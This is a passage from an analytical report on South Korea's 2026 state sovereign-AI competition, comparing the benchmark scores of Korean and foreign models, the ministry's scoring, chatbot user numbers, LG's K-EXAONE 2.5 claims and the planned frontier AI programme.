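| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.3 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| IFBench | 72.6 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 78.2 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 56.2 | 66.0 | 62.3 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 68.2 | – | 70.4 | 76.2 |
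| τ³-Banking | 14.2 | – | 19.6 | 35.3 |

K-EXAONE 2.0 is last in every row. Different test settings can't explain the gaps on the two Korean tests, because developers who tested the same foreign models got scores within a point of each other. LG and SK Telecom both tested Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1, and SK Telecom and Upstage both tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other rows are less certain, since developers' scores for the same model can differ more. On AA-LCR, Motif lists GLM-5.1 at 68.0 and LG lists it at 62.3.

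A.X K2's Korean scores are as good as any in these comparisons. It scored 80.5 on KMMLU-Pro and 91.6 on CLIcK, the same scores LG measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. SK Telecom overstated the model's general progress, though. It announced an average gain of 32.2 percentage points over A.X K1 on 14 tests, but the average of the scores on the model page rises from 56.6 to 74.8, which is 18.2 points, or 32.2 percent.

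Motif's results table has no Korean test, but the company trained for Korean conversation, giving no reward to answers that mixed in unnecessary English or used impolite forms.

LG AI Research says the average score across 24 tests rose from 63.3 for K-EXAONE to 70.1. A plain average of the 24 scores on the model page gives 66.9 and 73.3, so LG must have calculated its figures another way, but the gain is similar. Nearly half of the gain comes from ROK-Fortress, a safety test, and OpenAI-MRCR, which tests finding passages in very long texts. The OpenAI-MRCR score rose from 52.3 to 94.4.

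On Ko-LongBench, LG's in-house test of long Korean documents, conversations and stories, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 89.6, up from 86.8. LG's announcement compares that with GLM-5.1's 83.6, but the model page also lists two higher scores, 91.3 for Qwen3.5 and 91.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Upstage also has an in-house test, Ko-GDPval, and reports a much larger gain on it. The test consists of 170 office tasks in Korean from 58 occupations, in which the model must produce finished spreadsheets, reports or slides. One task is to check a ledger against four money-laundering rules and deliver a report for the regulator and a matching workbook. The first Solar Open scored 3.4, and Solar Open 2 scored 86.8. That is level with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 86.9 and well ahead of two small closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 68.3 and GPT-5.4 mini at 59.4.

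The first Solar Open could hardly do such work, so the jump reflects a new skill more than better Korean. Upstage built a system to generate office tasks for training, in Korean as well as English, and then tested the model on the same kind of work. The company says it removed test material from the training data, but an independent test would be better evidence.

Its broader claim is better supported. Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 over nine Korean tests, against 84.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it still leads by 83.9 to 83.6 without Upstage's three in-house tests. Upstage reports that in a blind comparison over 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2 in 44.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 26.6%.

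### LG's lead on safety

LG reports a clear lead over foreign models only in safety. K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 on two safety tests, compared with 89.0 for Qwen3.5, 71.3 for GLM-5.1 and 65.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

LG wrote the first of them, KGC-Safety, on which K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 99.8 and its predecessor 96.1. It has 2,260 cases covering 226 kinds of risk, from incitement to violence to distortions of Korean history. One question tests whether the model will agree that defectors from North Korea aren't really citizens. An OpenAI model judges each answer against five criteria for that kind of risk, and an answer that violates any of them fails.

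*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, describes 1,235 tasks designed to extract sensitive information or dangerous help with weapons, political violence or crime. The tasks vary language and setting separately, so the same request may involve an American or a Korean military site, in English or Korean. Most of the models tested gave less harmful help when asked in Korean.

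Their score measures risk, so lower is better. Each task has a checklist of harmful details weighted from 1 to 3, and the risk is the share of the total weight that the answer reveals. An answer that reveals only the most serious of three items weighted 1, 2 and 3 scores 3/6, or 50%. LG reverses the scale so that higher scores mean safer models, and reports 89.5 for K-EXAONE 2.0 and 60.9 for K-EXAONE.

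A refusal counts as zero risk, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Lee and colleagues therefore pair each dangerous request with a harmless one on the same topic and count refusals of the harmless requests separately. LG's announcement doesn't include that count, and its safety scores alone can't show whether K-EXAONE 2.0 also refuses legitimate questions.

### How the ministry scored the four teams

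On 18 August the ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance and Motif would not. Two days later it published the best and average scores in each category (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

| Category | Maximum | Top team | Top score | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAII | 25 | Motif | 11.9 | 9.48 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | SK Telecom | 13.4 | 13.05 |
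| Outside experts | 35 | LG | 29.5 | 28.75 |
| Professional users | 15 | SK Telecom | 11.6 | 10.53 |
| Public | 10 | LG | 7.6 | 7.03 |

The AAII, or Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is an international composite score of model ability. The NIA benchmark covered seven areas, including Korean, mathematics and safety. Ten experts from industry, universities and research institutes judged each team's technology, results and likely contribution, and checked that its model met the minimum standard of originality. The professional users were 49 heads of AI start-ups. For the public vote, the ministry randomly selected 200 people within quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part.

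Upstage advanced without coming first in anything. The ministry did not publish the teams' total scores, but it released the gap between first and last place in each of the three main parts. *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026) reports gaps of 4.0 points on the benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert evaluation and 5.0 in the user evaluation.

Together, those gaps could outweigh any lead on the benchmarks. If team A came first on the benchmarks but last with both experts and users, and team B did the reverse, A would lead by 4.0 points on the benchmarks but trail by 2.4 with experts and 5.0 with users, finishing 3.4 points behind. User scores made up only 25 of the 100 points, but the gap between first and last was more than twice as large as in the expert scores, which made up 35.

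### The argument over Motif

Motif 3 scored 47 on the AAII, the highest of the four. The ministry evidently awarded the 25 points in proportion to the index, so a lead of ten index points gave a model only 2.5 more points in the competition.

The published figures also set limits on Motif's scores. No team scored above 13.4 on the NIA benchmark and the four averaged 13.05, so Motif must have scored at least 12.0. Adding its 11.9 on the AAII gives a benchmark total of at least 23.9, compared with an average of 22.5. If the ministry dropped the team with the lowest overall total, Motif's combined score from experts and users must have been at least 1.4 points below average.

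Critics argue that eliminating Motif defeats the purpose of the project. The ministry wanted a Korean model close to the world's best, but it eliminated the team that came closest on the main international measure. Motif's model also had the fewest active parameters of the four, and the team had joined half a year late.

The ministry replied that a useful model needs more than high test scores. After the first round it had faced calls for stricter originality checks and more attention to usability, and it raised the points for these from 10 to 15. Officials praised Motif's results on hard coding and agent tasks as close to those of the leading global companies, and vice minister Ryu Je-myung called the gaps between the teams very small. The ministry defended publishing only part of the scores, saying it wanted to help Korean AI companies grow and that full results could affect their business.

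Emphasizing usability is reasonable because developers can train models for the kinds of task an index contains. Motif trained specialist models for long documents, office work and declining to guess, all of which Artificial Analysis tests. But the ministry has not shown that users found Motif 3 less useful. Motif may have lost its points with the experts instead, which only separate scores from experts and users could confirm.

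## Users, customers and the new frontier programme since August 2026

Fewer than 250 people took part in the ministry's user evaluations in August. Outside the competition, about 30 million South Koreans use AI chatbots on their phones, and most of them use ChatGPT.

### Korean and foreign chatbot apps

Two research firms estimate monthly users, the number of people who open an app at least once in a month. ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026) gives WiseApp Retail's figures for September 2026. 이's *챗GPT, 한국서 1800만명 넘게 쓴다…이용시간도 2배 급증* (2026) gives Mobile Index's figures for October.

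| App | Developer | WiseApp, September 2026 | Mobile Index, October 2026 | Change in a year (Mobile Index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 24.7 million | 18.8 million | +43.8% |
| Gemini | Google | 9.9 million | – | – |
| Claude | Anthropic | 4.0 million | 2.1 million | about 15 times as many |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | 1.3 million | 0.6 million | −30.9% |
| A. ("A-dot") | SK Telecom | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | −42.5% |
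| Wrtn | Wrtn, a Korean company | 0.4 million | – | – |

WiseApp's and Mobile Index's counts of ChatGPT users differ by almost six million, and WiseApp's figure for Claude is nearly twice Mobile Index's, so the numbers are rough. But their figures for A. are close, and ChatGPT has about 18 times as many users as A. by one firm's count and 22 times as many by the other's. A. and Wrtn are the only Korean services in WiseApp's top ten.

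Both surveys leave out people who use AI only in a web browser. Mobile Index also warns that it may undercount Gemini, which people can open through Google's main app. WiseApp includes only general chatbots with their own app, so it misses AI features inside Naver's search service or KakaoTalk. This omission makes the Korean companies look weaker than they are, though the figures don't show by how much.

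Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use an app. Mobile Index counted about 790,000 new installations of ChatGPT in October, 16.2% fewer than a year earlier, while ChatGPT's monthly users rose by 43.8%. Claude had about 490,000 new installations.

The ranking changes again when apps are compared by revenue. Claude was second to ChatGPT among generative AI apps on Korean iPhones and iPads between 1 January and 5 June 2026, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *앤트로픽 '클로드' 성장세, 韓 AI 앱 매출 2위⋯챗GPT 추격* (정, 2026). Claude was ahead of Gemini by that measure, although WiseApp later found that Gemini had more than twice as many users.

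None of these figures covers companies that buy a model through an API or run it on their own machines, so the market shares of EXAONE and Solar among business customers are unknown.

### How the Korean companies reach users

LG has concentrated on industry and public agencies. In April 2026 it released EXAONE 4.5, a model that reads images as well as text. 권 and 서 reported in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (2026) that LG had put the model into two public services by July. One is the interior ministry's system for reporting safety hazards, and the other helps the food and drug safety ministry review new medicines.

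On 14 September LG presented a set of "expert" models based on EXAONE, which Nam described in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* (2026). EXAONE Tabular predicts future values from tables of numbers, and LG says it cuts the time a factory needs to respond to model changes by 85%. Omni-Inspect checks photographs of components for defects and can handle new products without retraining. The set also includes Business Intelligence for finance and Discovery for science.

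In LG's most striking example, the institute worked with LG Household & Health Care and used Discovery to screen 420,000 substances in one day. It picked out ramsidil, which could help prevent hair loss. LG says finding such a substance usually takes 22 months. The speed of the search doesn't show that ramsidil works. The customer was also another LG Group company, so sales to outside companies would be better evidence of demand.

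SK Telecom has a consumer app, A., and Upstage plans to reach the public through the web portal Daum. In *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026), Upstage also says it will add Asian languages, and SK Telecom says it will build on its experience of bringing its models into industry and daily life. Neither company gave user targets when it set out these plans in August.

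Naver puts AI into its search service and sells models through its cloud business. 변 (2026), in *AI로 묻고 검색으로 확인…챗GPT 이용자 네이버·구글 교차 이용 급증했다*, reports that about 16.5 million people used both ChatGPT and Naver in September, roughly nine in ten of the people Mobile Index counted as ChatGPT users that month. The overlap shows that Naver has kept its audience, but not how many of those people used HyperCLOVA X.

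Kakao announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, added ChatGPT to its messaging app KakaoTalk that October, and released its own Kanana-2 in December. KakaoTalk gives Kakao a larger potential audience than any Korean chatbot app has, but some of that audience now uses a foreign model through Kakao.

The government is also funding a project called "AI for All", which will offer everyone a general chatbot, along with agents for public services and specialised tasks, all using Korean models. On 28 August 2026 the ministry chose three consortia to run it, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and the telecoms company KT. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, puts the project's proposed 2027 budget at 250 billion won, including rent for about 2,000 Nvidia B200 processors.

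The ministry expects that to be enough for ten million daily users, about nine times as many people as open A. in a month. If they all came, the state would spend 25,000 won (about $19) a year on each. But that many people may not come. A. has found it hard to keep users who can easily switch to ChatGPT.

### K-EXAONE 2.5 and the 70% claim

LG opened a free API for K-EXAONE 2.5 on 9 November 2026. Developers, companies and research institutes can get a key from LG's platform and use the model in their own services. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) calls K-EXAONE 2.5 a technical verification model, which LG made by training its second-round model for eight more weeks. LG wanted to test new training methods before using them in its third-round model, due in January 2027.

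The reports of the launch mention no release of weights. K-EXAONE 2.0 has open weights, so a company can keep its own copy and run it without sending data to LG. An API user depends on LG to keep the service running and free of charge.

LG measured the scores below itself, using public datasets, and 전 (2026) reported them in *LG AI연구원, ‘K-엑사원 2.5’ 무료로 푼다...8주 추가 학습에 성능 70%↑*. All four tests concern agents, which plan a task and use tools to complete it.

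| Test | K-EXAONE 2.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM 5.3 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (automating office work) | 74.6 | 74.9 | 71.6 |
| Claw-Eval (solving problems at work) | 77.3 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 78.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (writing and repairing software) | 59.2 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Plain average | 72.3 | 71.2 | 73.1 |

K-EXAONE 2.5 is level with both Chinese models except in software, where GLM leads by almost five points. K-EXAONE 2.0 did badly at such work in the second round and came last on the banking test τ³-Banking. But LG chose the tests, and it compared K-EXAONE 2.5 with a model from DeepSeek's smaller Flash line rather than the Pro model it had used in July.

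LG also said that a combined score over 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. The rise is measured against LG's own August model, so it doesn't show how LG compares with its rivals. The combined score can't be the average of 70.1 that LG reported for K-EXAONE 2.0 over 24 benchmarks in July, because a 70% rise would take that average to 119 on a scale that ends at 100.

LG must have used different tests or combined them in another way. An average can rise by 70% only if it starts below 59. An average of mostly agent tests could start that low, since K-EXAONE 2.0 scored only 14.2 on the banking test.

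The method of averaging can also make a large difference. Suppose a model improves from 80 to 84 on one test and from 15 to 45 on another. Its average score rises from 47.5 to 64.5, a gain of 36%. But the gains on the separate tests are 5% and 200%, which average 102.5%. When percentage gains are averaged this way, a few tests with very low starting scores can dominate the result.

Neither 전 nor 황 lists the 24 measures or explains how LG combined them. The claim is consistent with a large improvement on tasks that the August model did badly on, but not with a 70% improvement on every task. Since the API is open, outsiders can run their own tests.

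### The third stage and the frontier programme

The third stage of the state competition began in September 2026, with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage still in it. The ministry now expects it to last until the end of January 2027, a month longer than planned, and will choose two teams in mid-February.

The government is also starting a separate programme for frontier AI, meaning models close to the best in the world. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained both programmes to reporters on 2 October. The table draws on two accounts of that briefing, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) and *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), and on the budget proposal that 서 described.

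| | State competition, third stage | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 95% of the performance of leading models from the last six months | close to the top Chinese open models, with a formal target still to come |
| Who can take part | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | also companies outside the competition, including start-ups |
| Selection | two teams in mid-February 2027 | February 2027 at the earliest |
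| Processors | about 1,000 for each team | 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class |
| Form of support | processors and data | 4.7 trillion won of state investment, with private money to match |

The figure of 1,000 processors comes from Ryu, who said that giving "1,000 GPUs each" would not be enough to keep up with frontier models. "Each" suggests he meant 1,000 per team, but he didn't name the chip. If he meant B200s, 1,000 would be about twice the first-round offer.

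Most of the frontier money is for hardware. The September proposal allocated 3.85 trillion won for the 10,000 processors (385 million won each), 800 billion for data and 25 billion for researchers. The sum is 4.675 trillion won, which probably explains why some reports give the total as 4.6 trillion and others as 4.7 trillion. The data budget is meant to buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality text and other material. SK Telecom pretrained A.X K2 on eight times as many tokens, so the new data could supplement an ordinary training corpus but not replace it.

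The state will use a new Future Response Fund to provide the money as equity instead of a grant, so the Korea Development Bank must assess any recipient's finances. As of October, the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special company for the project or whether to allow foreign investors.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, reports that the science ministry's AI budget stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, about 85% more than in 2026. The ministry had said it would invite applications as soon as the budget passed. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, gives March 2027 as the programme's start date.

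The frontier programme gives Naver, Kakao and Motif another chance at large-scale state support. Naver and Kakao passed up the extra place in January, but this programme offers far more money. The two winners of the competition won't automatically get a place in it. Ryu said the ministry was considering giving them some advantage, as long as it did not distort the use of the money.

### Should Korea run both?

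In July, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon was already arguing for two tracks and put the cost of a frontier effort at 3.5 trillion won, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요”* (2026). In August he said the competition's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". By late September there were reports that the ministry might cancel the last round, and Bae promised on Facebook that it would go ahead.

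He argues for the frontier programme on the grounds that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become much wider. He told parliament on 6 October that Korea needed such a model to respond to cyberattacks and work on problems people had not been able to solve. Officials pointed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a sign of how quickly the best models were improving.

Bae defends the existing competition on different grounds. He wrote that industry doesn't need a huge model for every job and should choose models by cost, speed, security and specialisation. He also argued that cancelling the competition would waste skills the teams had built over the past year.

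Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that the two tracks can stay separate. He told Lee Gyu-lee of The Korea Times that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public agencies will probably use its model instead of the competition's. He questions whether the government should continue the older project just to stick to its policy, and thinks concentrating resources on frontier AI could work better.

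Whether Bae is right depends on how much buyers care about price. George Cameron, co-founder of Artificial Analysis, said at LG's September event that performance was still the most important factor, but that cost and speed mattered more as companies moved from trials to large-scale use. That supports Bae's view that there is room for cheaper models. It is weaker support for this competition, whose three remaining teams entered models of 250 to 750 billion parameters in the second round. If the aim is cheap models for particular industries, LG's expert models are closer to it than any the ministry has been scoring.

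Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, wants the government to define its goal first. He points out that the competition was already supposed to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He recommends that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for the same datasets. His concern about paying twice has some basis, because the state already supplied the competition's teams with data and now plans to spend 800 billion won on more.

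Ryu partly accepted the criticism about goals. He said it was unrealistic to aim for parity with American companies and that experts were helping the ministry replace the vague 95% target with something specific. Companies and experts had also told the ministry that spreading processors across several teams would not close the gap. That is a good reason to concentrate the money, but it also counts against the competition's design, which divided resources among five teams at the start.

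The timetable is a more immediate problem for LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. An expert who helped judge the competition complained that the frontier programme would invite applications in December, two months before the competition's result. The teams may have to prepare a bid while finishing their third-round models, without knowing how much a win in February will count. In early October, a month into the third round, the ministry was also still discussing the evaluation criteria with them. Ryu said the ministry would choose two winners as planned, but was considering whether to change the form of their support in 2027.

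Members of parliament have questioned how the government reached its decision. At the audit on 6 October, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party demanded the records of the meetings. According to 서's *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (2026), Bae said he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities. He said the programme was still at the ideas stage and that officials had not written up all the minutes.

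After the budget passed, some of the criticism turned to demand for Korean AI. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should become the first customer of Korean AI companies. Many have good technology but can't win clients because they have no sales record, and a public contract would give them one. He warned that if the state built its own chatbots, it could take business from the companies it was trying to help. AI for All avoids part of that problem by paying companies to run the service. But its money goes to consortia led by three large companies, and Ko was mainly concerned about start-ups.
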